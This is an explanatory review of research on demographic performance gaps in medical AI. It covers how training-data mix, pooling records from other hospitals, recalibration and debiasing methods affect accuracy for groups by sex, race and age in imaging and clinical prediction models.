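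When Olesen and colleagues balanced drains between men and women in the CheXpert test set, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. They attribute a large part of the gap to the shortcut. This is uncertain because non-experts supplied some of the drain labels, and the men and women may also have differed in their other illnesses. If they are right, the gap is a data problem that recruiting more women would not solve. The training set would need more X-rays of untreated patients, who are also the people most in need of a diagnosis.

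*Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) varied men's share of COVID-19 X-rays in 11 steps. Average accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%, an apparently reassuring result. But the main results pool men and women, so a loss for one sex could cancel a gain for the other. The COVID-19 images also came from one hospital group and the comparison images from the NIH collection, so a network might have scored well through the shortcut of telling the two sources apart.

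### Which groups respond to their share

Alloula and colleagues asked why changing the training mix affects a model's performance on some groups but not others. They split the same images in many ways, including by sex, age, scanner and camera angle. For each split, they retrained the model on 11 sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the change in a group's balanced accuracy as that group's share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill patients the model correctly identifies as ill and the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy.

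The table gives slopes from retraining whole networks on MIMIC's chest X-rays and on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions.

| How the images were split | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Age | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| White or non-white | −0.003 | |
| Front or side view | 0.034 | |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | |
| Location of the lesion on the body | | 0.082 |
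| Source of the photographs | | 0.129 |
| At random | 0.000 | −0.010 |

A slope of 0.058 means that replacing every photograph of the other sex with one of the patient's own sex adds about 6 percentage points. For chest X-rays the figure is less than half a point. This effect is probably smaller than the harm Larrazabal and colleagues found because these networks had trained on more than 33,000 MIMIC X-rays of both sexes before the experiment began, so even a model with no women in its retraining set had already trained on many X-rays of women. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the effect of the training mix was up to about ten times as large as when they retrained only the final layer.

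The proposed explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. "Latent" refers to the list of numbers that a network produces for each image. If the network produces similar numbers for women and men with fluid around their lungs, and similar numbers for healthy women and men, a rule that separates ill from healthy men will also work for women. Replacing men's images with women's in the training set then makes little difference. But front and side views of the chest produce quite different numbers. A rule learned from front views may be useless for side views, so the model needs examples of both.

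The theorem behind this idea measures separation by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups have of falling in the same region. It is 0 if the groups' numbers have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance between two groups is at most ε, both among ill patients and among healthy ones. For any two final layers that learned from different mixes:

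change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute changes in balanced accuracy. In the proof, a model flags every patient whose numbers fall in a certain region. The share of a group's ill patients in that region is within ε of the share of all ill patients there, and the same is true of healthy patients. Under each model, the group's accuracy is therefore within ε of the overall accuracy, so between two models it can change by at most 2ε more than the overall accuracy does. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 4.5 points.

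The theorem assumes a yes-or-no prediction and a fixed test population. It also assumes that retraining changes only the rule applied to the lists of numbers, not the lists themselves. It shows when the training mix cannot matter much, but it does not prove that a well-separated group will benefit from more images.

In practice, Alloula and colleagues could only approximate ε. They compared the groups on one number in the list at a time and averaged the distances. The distance between whole lists is at least as large as the distance on any single number, so this average may be too low to guarantee the limit. Small samples have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. In the skin data, even random groups appeared so far apart that the calculated limit was above 50 points, which is too high to be useful.

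The measure was better at ranking groups. Greater separation went with greater sensitivity to the training mix, including when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch. When they trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty for separating groups, the average slope fell from 0.010 to about zero, which suggests that separation is a cause of this sensitivity and not just a correlate. However, overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a model that has lost useful information might respond less to any change in its data.

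### Checking before collecting

A team could use this ranking before recruiting anyone. The team would run the images it already has through an existing model, compare the resulting numbers between groups with the same diagnosis, and collect more images from the groups whose numbers differ most.

Alloula and colleagues tested the effect of balancing training data on CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two chest X-ray foundation models, which are large models that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. Imaging differences such as front or side view separated the X-rays most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As expected from this ranking, balancing the images by view or type of scan raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race did little. A team with a limited budget for more X-rays would do better to collect the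 views its data lacks.

The method is hard to apply to patients missing from the data because it needs enough images from a group to measure the separation, and a small sample makes the group look more distinct than it is. The lack of effect for "non-white" patients also does not rule out an effect for Black or Asian patients separately.

Separation also does not show which group the model serves worse. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) examined Rad-DINO, a related model, and found that how strongly it encoded a characteristic did not reliably predict fair results. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which concerns whether changing the mix would help. Men and women could have almost identical numbers and still have unequal error because of chest drains or wrong labels.

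### Hearts, skin and brains

Heart scans provide some of the clearest evidence that a group's share of the training set can matter. In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) trained networks to outline the heart's chambers and muscle in MRI scans from UK Biobank. Every training set had 176 people, and in the race experiments half of them were women. The researchers scored each network's outlines by their overlap with an expert's, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

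| Share of Black or Asian people in training | Black | White, trained with Black people | Asian | White, trained with Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

Including just 44 Black people in the training set removed most of the shortfall and did not lower white people's scores. The sex mix hardly mattered. Women's score was 0.955 with no women in the training set and 0.959 with only women. With an even racial mix, scores were higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. Lee and colleagues suspect that the white participants' hearts varied more, which would make them harder to outline.

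The real data are far from an even mix. Of the 4,928 UK Biobank participants with expert outlines available for a later study, 238 (about 5%) were Black. A random sample would therefore fall in the range where more Black participants help most. The benefit to patients is less certain, because errors in the measures doctors use, such as how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, showed no clear trend as the mix changed.

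The later study, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025), found that a simple classifier could tell Black from white participants with about 95% accuracy from the network's internal numbers, whatever the mix in the training set. Alloula and colleagues would expect this kind of separation to make a model sensitive to that mix. Most of the difference between the groups lay outside the heart, in places such as the fat under the skin. Cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced a race classifier's accuracy from 96% to 55%, close to guessing. It also narrowed the gap between the groups in the quality of the outlines, but did not close it.

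*Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022) reports that discarding scans to create a much smaller, racially balanced training set greatly reduced the gap but gave poorer results overall. Recruiting more Black participants would balance the training set without that loss.

In dermatology, retraining two existing models on new images narrowed the gap in their performance between light and dark skin. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset from 656 photographs taken at Stanford's clinics. Biopsies had established whether each lesion was cancerous. The researchers matched lesions on dark skin with lesions on light skin by diagnosis, age and sex, as far as they could.

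| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

These figures are AUCs, so DeepDerm initially performed no better than chance on dark skin. Its original gap of 0.11 and the other model's gap of 0.15 were both larger than the average gap of 0.07 in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis.

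This experiment made the training set larger, and the new images differed in more than skin tone. They also came from Stanford's cameras and included uncommon diseases, which probably explains much of DeepDerm's improvement on light skin. The HAM10000 model is better evidence for the value of diverse skin tones, because it improved by 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin. None of these estimates is precise, because the whole dataset has only 48 cancers on dark skin.

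Daneshjou and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to judge the photographs. As a group, the dermatologists caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. A larger dataset labelled by eye would therefore have label bias against dark-skinned patients.

Training on equal numbers of men and women can still leave a large gap in accuracy between them. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) selected 432 people, with equal numbers of men and women of similar age. They trained 50 networks on brain scans from different samples of this group. Average balanced accuracy was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. Dementia severity scores were similar in male and female patients, so more advanced disease in women is unlikely to explain the difference.

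Adding more men to the training set might still help. When Klingenberg and colleagues halved the training set, accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that more patients would improve the networks further. The experiment did not vary the share of men, so it shows only that equal numbers of men and women were not enough.

### Foundation models with few examples

Developers often adapt a foundation model with only a few hundred examples of a disease. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best mix of patient ages depends on the number of examples. For one task, they retrained models to detect an enlarged heart, using 5,000 X-rays without the condition and 100 to 500 with it. The patients were all under 60, all 60 or over, or a mixture.

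The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks more true cases above false alarms. With 100 positive examples, a specialist chest X-ray model scored 0.643 when trained on older patients, 0.596 when trained on younger patients and 0.538 when trained on the mixture. With 500, training on either age group alone was not significantly better than training on the mixture. As the number of examples increased, this model shifted towards doing better with younger patients' X-rays, while a general-purpose model on the same task shifted towards doing better with older patients' X-rays.

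Surprisingly, the mixture did worse than either age group alone. The formula that Rolf and colleagues fitted would not predict this, since having some records from each group should help more than having none from one of them. The result may be due to chance, because Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues accounted for uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not for variation between training runs. Their results are a reason to distrust any fixed rule for choosing the best mix, but they are weak evidence for training on a single age group.

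### From an experiment to a hospital's decision

When a researcher sets the mix of patients in the training set and repeats the experiment on many random samples, consistent differences between the resulting models must come from the change in training data. Comparing hospitals' existing models cannot establish the cause, because those models differ in many other ways. But changing one group's share also changes the share of any other feature that is more common in its records. If women's X-rays more often came from portable scanners, increasing women's share would also increase the share of portable-scanner images, and the experiment would measure the combined effect.

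Fixing the size of the training set also means that a group's share and its number change together. In the heart experiment, moving from 0% to 25% Black participants added 44 Black people and removed 44 white people. Those 44 Black people would be nearly as useful in a training set of 5,000 if their number is what matters, but they might have almost no effect there if their share matters. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to keep the 44 Black participants and vary the number of white participants.

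Most of the X-ray experiments measured AUC, which does not depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 models that each used one threshold for all groups, and attributed the differences between races and between men and women to that shared threshold. A model with equal AUCs for men and women could still miss ill women more often than ill men.

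Hospitals also face a different choice from the one in these experiments. A hospital that recruits more women can keep its men's records, so a model can improve for women without getting worse for men. The new patients may also come from another clinic that uses different scanners and records disease differently.

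## Experiments that add data from other hospitals

A hospital with few Black patients can rarely recruit thousands more, but it may be able to use the records of Black patients treated elsewhere. Advocates of open health data propose this kind of sharing, so the most relevant test of their case is to add another hospital's records to a training set and see which patients benefit. Experiments that vary the mix of patients within one large dataset do not test the main difficulty, which is that hospitals differ in their equipment, treatments, disease rates and record-keeping.

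Even a simple measurement can mean different things in two hospitals. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared intensive-care records from Dresden with MIMIC's records from Boston. Models trained on the Boston records associated a lower percentage of oxygen in the air a patient breathes with a higher risk of death. Models trained on the Dresden records learned the reverse, probably because Dresden's staff record ordinary room air as 21% oxygen for patients not on a ventilator. A model trained on both hospitals' records would have to fit two opposite patterns. Adding another hospital's records reduces the variance that comes from a small sample, but it can also introduce patterns that are false for the patients the model will serve.

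### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Pooling can also give a model a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because most of its images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labelling software counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

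A network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained at one hospital alone did about as well on that hospital's images, with AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, so pooling the data hardly helped either hospital.

The combined score was so high because, in about 73% of the pairs of patients that the AUC compares, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank all of those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861.

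A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. Another network perfectly separated images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, so data from a single hospital can contain the same kind of shortcut.

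Zech and colleagues then tested whether a network relies more on the hospital when disease rates differ more between hospitals. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They tested the networks on patients from the same two hospitals and from a third source in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
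|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained on unequal rates seemed to do better at the original hospitals but did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but one would expect this pattern from a network that had partly learned to recognise hospitals.

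A hospital may use another hospital's data to add patients from one group to its training set. If nearly all the Black patients in the pooled set come from a hospital with a high rate of pneumonia, a network may learn to associate that hospital's scanner with pneumonia. It could then underestimate the risk for Black patients whose X-rays come from another scanner.

### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

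In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding another hospital's data does harm. They used four open collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and the Spanish PadChest) and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on both hospitals' images. They tested both networks on patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital. They defined worst-group performance as the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

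Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group performance in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because the second hospital also supplied part of the test set, which gave the network trained on both hospitals an advantage. When Compton and colleagues discarded images to keep the training set the same size, the proportion rose to 51%.

The researchers looked for signs that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC's images and 1.3% of the NIH's. A network that predicts pneumonia for MIMIC patients and no pneumonia for NIH patients will gain accuracy on MIMIC's ill patients and the NIH's healthy ones. It will lose accuracy on MIMIC's healthy patients and, more dangerously, on the NIH's ill ones. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose in the first two groups and fell in the other two. A network could also identify which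 of four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, using only a square of 8 by 8 pixels from its centre.

Harm was more common when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Adding NIH images, which had the lowest or nearly the lowest rate for most of the diseases, did harm in 59% of comparisons, while adding MIMIC images did so in 33%. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

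One remedy is to balance the two hospitals' disease rates by discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of them. In the 61 cases where plain pooling had helped, balancing made the network worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

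The 43% figure does not show how often pooling widens gaps between races or sexes, because Compton and colleagues did not divide patients by either. Their worst-group accuracy was also very low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, which suggests that the networks classified most of the ill patients as healthy. Adding a hospital with little disease tends to lower every predicted risk, so a lower alert threshold might have undone some of the damage.

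*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes the chest-drain shortcut as overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in the other. In the paper's tests, adjusting the predictions for the groups' different disease rates worked much better than the other methods.

### Choosing the most similar hospitals

If some hospitals help and others harm, a developer needs a way to choose among them. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the choice as a trade-off between the benefit of a larger sample and the cost of distribution shift. In a simplified version of their model, the distance between the training data and the target hospital's patients is an average, weighted by number of records:

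distance = (local records / all records) × local distance + (borrowed records / all records) × borrowed distance

Suppose a hospital's own 1,000 records are at distance 0 from the target and another hospital's records are at distance 0.4. Adding 1,000 of the other hospital's records puts the training set at 0.2, and adding 3,000 puts it at 0.3. Each extra record also reduces variance by less than the one before, so adding records can help at first and hurt later. Realistic measures of distance do not average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently different source still moves the training data away from the target.

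Researchers tested how adding data from other hospitals affects models that predict death, using the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive-care stays each. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race or death rates did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

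One rule for choosing which hospitals to add data from uses a second model, which predicts which of two hospitals each record came from. If its predictions are barely better than chance, the hospitals are similar, and the developer should add data from similar hospitals first. At hospital 199, a model trained on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar instead lowered it to 0.826.

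The rule is only a rough guide. The correlation between dissimilarity and the change in AUC was −0.30, so dissimilarity accounts for about 9% of the variation, and the correlation came from models trained entirely at another hospital instead of on a mixture. Following the rule also did not consistently help the worst-served group. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58% to 83%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the groups at hospital 199 were too small to measure reliably.

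### Borrowing for one group of patients

Two of the same researchers then studied particular groups. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used the same 12 hospitals, where the share of Black patients ranges from 1% to 53%. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 local patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another of the hospitals, or 1,000 more local patients as a control, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. In a separate experiment, they added only patients from the other hospital who belonged to the group they wanted to help.

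Changes in overall accuracy often differed from changes for smaller groups. At hospital 458, adding any hospital's data improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, overall accuracy improved while accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably, and for some groups, adding data from the hospital itself also reduced accuracy. Adding local patients usually helped, but there was typically another hospital whose patients helped more.

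Tan and colleagues tested three sensible rules for choosing a source:

- Pick the hospital where the target group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Pick the hospital with the most patients from that group.
- Pick the hospital whose patients from that group most resemble the local ones, using the similarity score from the 2024 study.

None of the three rules reliably predicted improvement. With logistic regression and with models built from decision trees, no rule was significantly related to the change in a group's accuracy. With a neural network designed for data that change over time, all three rules worked for Black patients but not for the other groups. These results count against the expectation that a more diverse source will automatically help, but they do not show that diversity never helps. Seven of the 12 hospitals have fewer than 300 Black patients, so many comparisons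 were too noisy to reveal a modest benefit.

Tan and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston records, and treated three types of admission (elective, emergency and urgent) as separate sources, calling them "departments". Again, the effects differed between groups and the rules based on share and number failed. This check adds little because at least some of the labels on its results must be wrong. When testing the rules, the paper lists accuracy changes for white patients that are identical to those it gives elsewhere for all patients together, and the figures for the other groups are shifted in the same way.

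### Mean discrepancy and recalibration

What did track a group's accuracy was mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have the outcome and the share that actually does:

mean discrepancy = |predicted share − actual share|

Suppose 10 of 100 Black patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths. The mean discrepancy is 6 percentage points. The model must have missed at least 6 deaths, so its accuracy for this group cannot exceed 94%. In general, accuracy is at most 1 minus the mean discrepancy. But a small discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy. If the model predicted exactly 10 deaths but picked the wrong 10 patients, its mean discrepancy would be zero and its accuracy 80%.

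Accuracy for minority groups tended to rise when an added hospital reduced the mean discrepancy, so Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the hospital that reduces it most. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because a wrong total always means that some predictions are wrong. The rule is also hard to use for planning, because a developer must first obtain each hospital's records, retrain the model and test it on local patients, and could then compare the accuracies directly.

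If wrong totals are part of the problem, recalibration might fix them without new data. Tan and colleagues set aside 200 patients from the same mix as the training data and used them to fit a curve that converts the model's raw risks into adjusted ones. They conclude that combining recalibration with added data generally works best. Their averages support this much more strongly for white patients than for the other groups. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, middle or worst source.

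| Group | Source added | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |

Recalibration eliminated the harm from a bad choice of source hospital for white patients but increased it for everyone else. A likely reason is that the same curve was used for all groups. If 5% of the patients are Black, only about ten of the 200 would be, so the curve would mostly reflect white patients. Half of the 200 may also have come from the other hospital, which has a different death rate.

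Tan and colleagues also report that choosing a good source matters more than recalibrating. But they compared the best source without recalibration to the worst source with it. Developers also learn which source is best only after trying them all.

Recalibrating to the local disease rate avoids the second problem. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, pooled records from four US medical centres to predict whether an infection would resist a given antibiotic. They adjusted each prediction with a formula that works in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

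local odds = model's odds × (odds from the local rate / odds from the training rate)

Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk of resistance, which is odds of 0.25. If resistance is 10% in the training data and 25% locally, the odds are 0.111 in the training data and 0.333 locally, or three times as high. Multiplying the patient's odds by 3 gives 0.75, which is a risk of 43%. This adjustment assumes that resistant infections look the same in the records everywhere and differ only in how common they are.

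When the researchers left out one centre at a time and applied the model there, the adjustment improved calibration in 15 of 20 cases and reduced the average error in predicted risk from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. They used the actual resistance rate among the test patients, which a hospital would have to estimate from earlier cases. They did not test the adjustment separately by race, but a hospital that knows a group's disease rate could apply the same formula to that group.

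Pooling also caused fewer problems here than it did with X-rays. Adding the patient's centre as an input changed the model's median AUC by less than 0.001. The centres were all large academic hospitals, and their resistance rates were usually within 3 percentage points of the rate in the training data, so identifying the centre would have added little to the prediction.

### How supporters of sharing reply

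Supporters of data sharing can accept all these results and still want the data, because nobody has to pool it indiscriminately. Plain pooling also works in some cases. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* found that models trained on several groups of patients did better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group.

Records from other hospitals also help most where local ones are scarce. Bohlen and colleagues combined data from nearly 56,000 Boston patients with data from varying numbers of Dresden patients. Adding the Boston data improved predictions of death in Dresden when there were fewer than about 500 Dresden patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a moderately flexible model and 4,250 for a highly flexible one. Above those numbers, models trained only on Dresden data did better.

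*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three US health systems that had converted their records to a common format. When each system already had all its own data, training on all three raised the best model's average AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. When a system had little local data, a model trained on the other two generally beat a local one, but local models caught up after roughly 3,000 patients. Neither study reports results by race, but a hospital with 3,000 patients, of whom 150 are Black, still has too little data on its Black patients.

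Developers can also select or weight the data they add from other hospitals. Yin (2026), in *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning*, studied suicide risk in 636,758 patients at 27 Connecticut hospitals. Suicide attempts are too rare at any one hospital to support a stable model, and pooling data from every hospital hides real differences between them. Grouping hospitals whose risk factors had similar weights improved predictions for individual hospitals. *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching* (2025) goes further and matches similar kinds of patients across hospitals, since excluding a whole hospital's data could waste hundreds of thousands of useful records.

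These methods need data from some patients at the hospital that will use the model. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) combines models from several sites. It did as well as or better than a simpler pooled method at 9 of 10 target sites, but offered no improvement when it had no data from the target site. In *TAC* (2026), a method for outlining tumours on scans, experts first label some of the target hospital's scans, and those labels are then used to select which outside scans to add.

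Data from another hospital is useful for testing a model even if it isn't used for training. Zech and colleagues' network, trained on pooled hospital data, looked excellent until they tested it on each hospital separately and on data from Indiana. A developer with no outside records could have believed the network was detecting pneumonia when it was relying on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from.

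The strongest part of the reply is that researchers need access to data sources to find out which ones help. Compton, Shen, Tan and their colleagues could show the dangers of pooling only because the X-ray collections, eICU and MIMIC were open to them. Hospitals can use federated learning to train a joint model without exchanging records, but they still need a way to check whether the model works for each group.

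A hospital with access to other hospitals' records still needs local patients for that check. Hospital 199 has 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven, and one changed prediction would move the measured accuracy for Black patients by 14 percentage points. Even if the hospital added a thousand Black patients' records from elsewhere to its training data, it could not tell whether they had improved predictions for its own Black patients.

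## Comparisons of debiasing with changes to the data

A hospital that cannot get more records can still debias its model by changing how the model uses the records it has. This requires no recruitment, consent forms or agreements with other hospitals. If debiasing closed performance gaps between patient groups without making anyone worse off, there would be much less reason to spend years collecting representative data.

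### Three ways to debias a model

Suppose a hospital has records of 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and could end up with any of three models.

| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average over all patients | Average with groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 12.0% | 20% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 14% | 20% | 14.6% | 17% | 20% |
| Model 3 | 19% | 19% | 19.0% | 19% | 19% |

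Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so it favours model 1, which is wrong about nearly a third of group B. Reweighting counts each group B patient nine times, which gives the two groups equal influence and favours model 2. Resampling has much the same effect, because it uses each group B record nine times as often.

Worst-group training minimises the highest group error, so it selects model 3. Compared with model 2, model 3 has an error one point lower for group B and five points higher for group A. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. After each small adjustment to the model, group DRO multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss measures the model's current error on that group and η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

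If both weights start at 0.5, η is 1, and the losses are 0.2 for group A and 0.6 for group B, the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. Another step with the same losses makes them 0.31 and 0.69. Group B's weight stops growing once its loss is no higher than group A's. The method can fail if a flexible network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero for both groups even if the model still makes more mistakes on new patients from group B.

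Group-specific thresholds change only who gets an alert. Suppose each group has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and the model issues an alert at 50% risk. It catches 80 ill patients in group A and 60 in group B, with 10 false alarms in each. Lowering group B's threshold to 30% catches 20 more ill patients but adds 20 false alarms. The false negative rate is then 20% in both groups, and each group's AUC is unchanged.

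The drawback is that a patient with a 40% risk now gets an alert in group B but not in group A. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) warn in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* that such debiasing can move decisions away from thresholds set in clinical guidelines or chosen by weighing a treatment's benefits and harms.

### Levelling down

After the threshold change, 30% of healthy patients in group B get false alarms, compared with 10% in group A. A hospital that wanted equalized odds would have to make these rates equal too. It could look for a better model for group B, or it could raise the false alarm rate in group A to 30%, which would satisfy equalized odds but help nobody.

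Training penalties often have a similar result. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, added a penalty to the usual training goal:

total = prediction error + λ × difference between groups

The difference term measures how far the predicted risks in each group differ from those of all patients together, and λ sets the term's weight. The researchers trained models on 198,644 Stanford hospital patients, about 8 million people in an insurance database and 26,170 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. The outcomes included death, long stays and readmission. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, with six types of penalty and ten values of λ.

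The penalties usually narrowed the differences they targeted, but with few exceptions, a heavier penalty for unequal errors made the model worse for every group. One version penalized differences in predicted risk between age groups among patients who were later readmitted. At its heaviest setting in the Stanford readmission model, it also cut the disparity between age groups' overall predictions from 0.041 to 0.001, but the AUC fell substantially in every age group.

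Penalties for demographic parity, which push the average prediction towards the same level in each group, had more varied effects and sometimes improved the model for a group. The readmission model had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 for white patients, and one of these penalties, applied across racial groups, raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69. This estimate is imprecise, because a test set with a tenth of the patients would include only about 45 readmitted Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues also note that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that methods which impose equality as a strict constraint might do less damage.

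Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays from MIMIC and CheXpert. They increased the penalty in three methods for equalising errors between ethnic groups. A heavy enough penalty eliminated the gaps, but the AUC dropped sharply and calibration got worse. No setting improved the model's overall performance for any group, because whenever the model detected more positive cases, it also produced more false positives.

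Levelling down is hard to defend in medicine because diagnosing one patient accurately does not usually take anything from another. Suppose a model misses pneumonia in 10% of men and 20% of women, and there are 1,000 ill patients of each sex. Making the model miss 20% of men as well would raise the number of missed cases from 300 to 400 without helping any woman get diagnosed sooner. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself might call the equal rates an improvement, but the change would be hard to justify to the 100 additional men whose pneumonia was missed.

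The argument is weaker when a model allocates a scarce resource. If an intensive-care unit has ten beds, giving one to the wrong patient in one group denies it to someone else. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, therefore suggest judging allocation by the gap between groups and diagnosis by worst-group performance. Zhang and colleagues add a practical reason to prioritise worst-group performance. A team with the best possible model for the worst-served group can always equalise the groups later by making the model worse for everyone else, but it is much harder to improve a model that performs equally poorly for all groups.

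### Whether any method beats ordinary training

Other debiasing methods aim to help the worst-served group directly. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them, including group DRO, and none did better than balancing the groups by resampling. Balancing sometimes beat ordinary training and sometimes beat fitting a separate model to each group.

In a much larger comparison, Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms, including ordinary training, on ten public datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and body and brain scans. The datasets ranged from 110 scans to 370,955 images. They ranked the algorithms on each dataset and tested whether any was consistently better. No algorithm significantly beat ordinary training on worst-group AUC, the gap between groups or overall AUC, either on data from the original source or on data from elsewhere.

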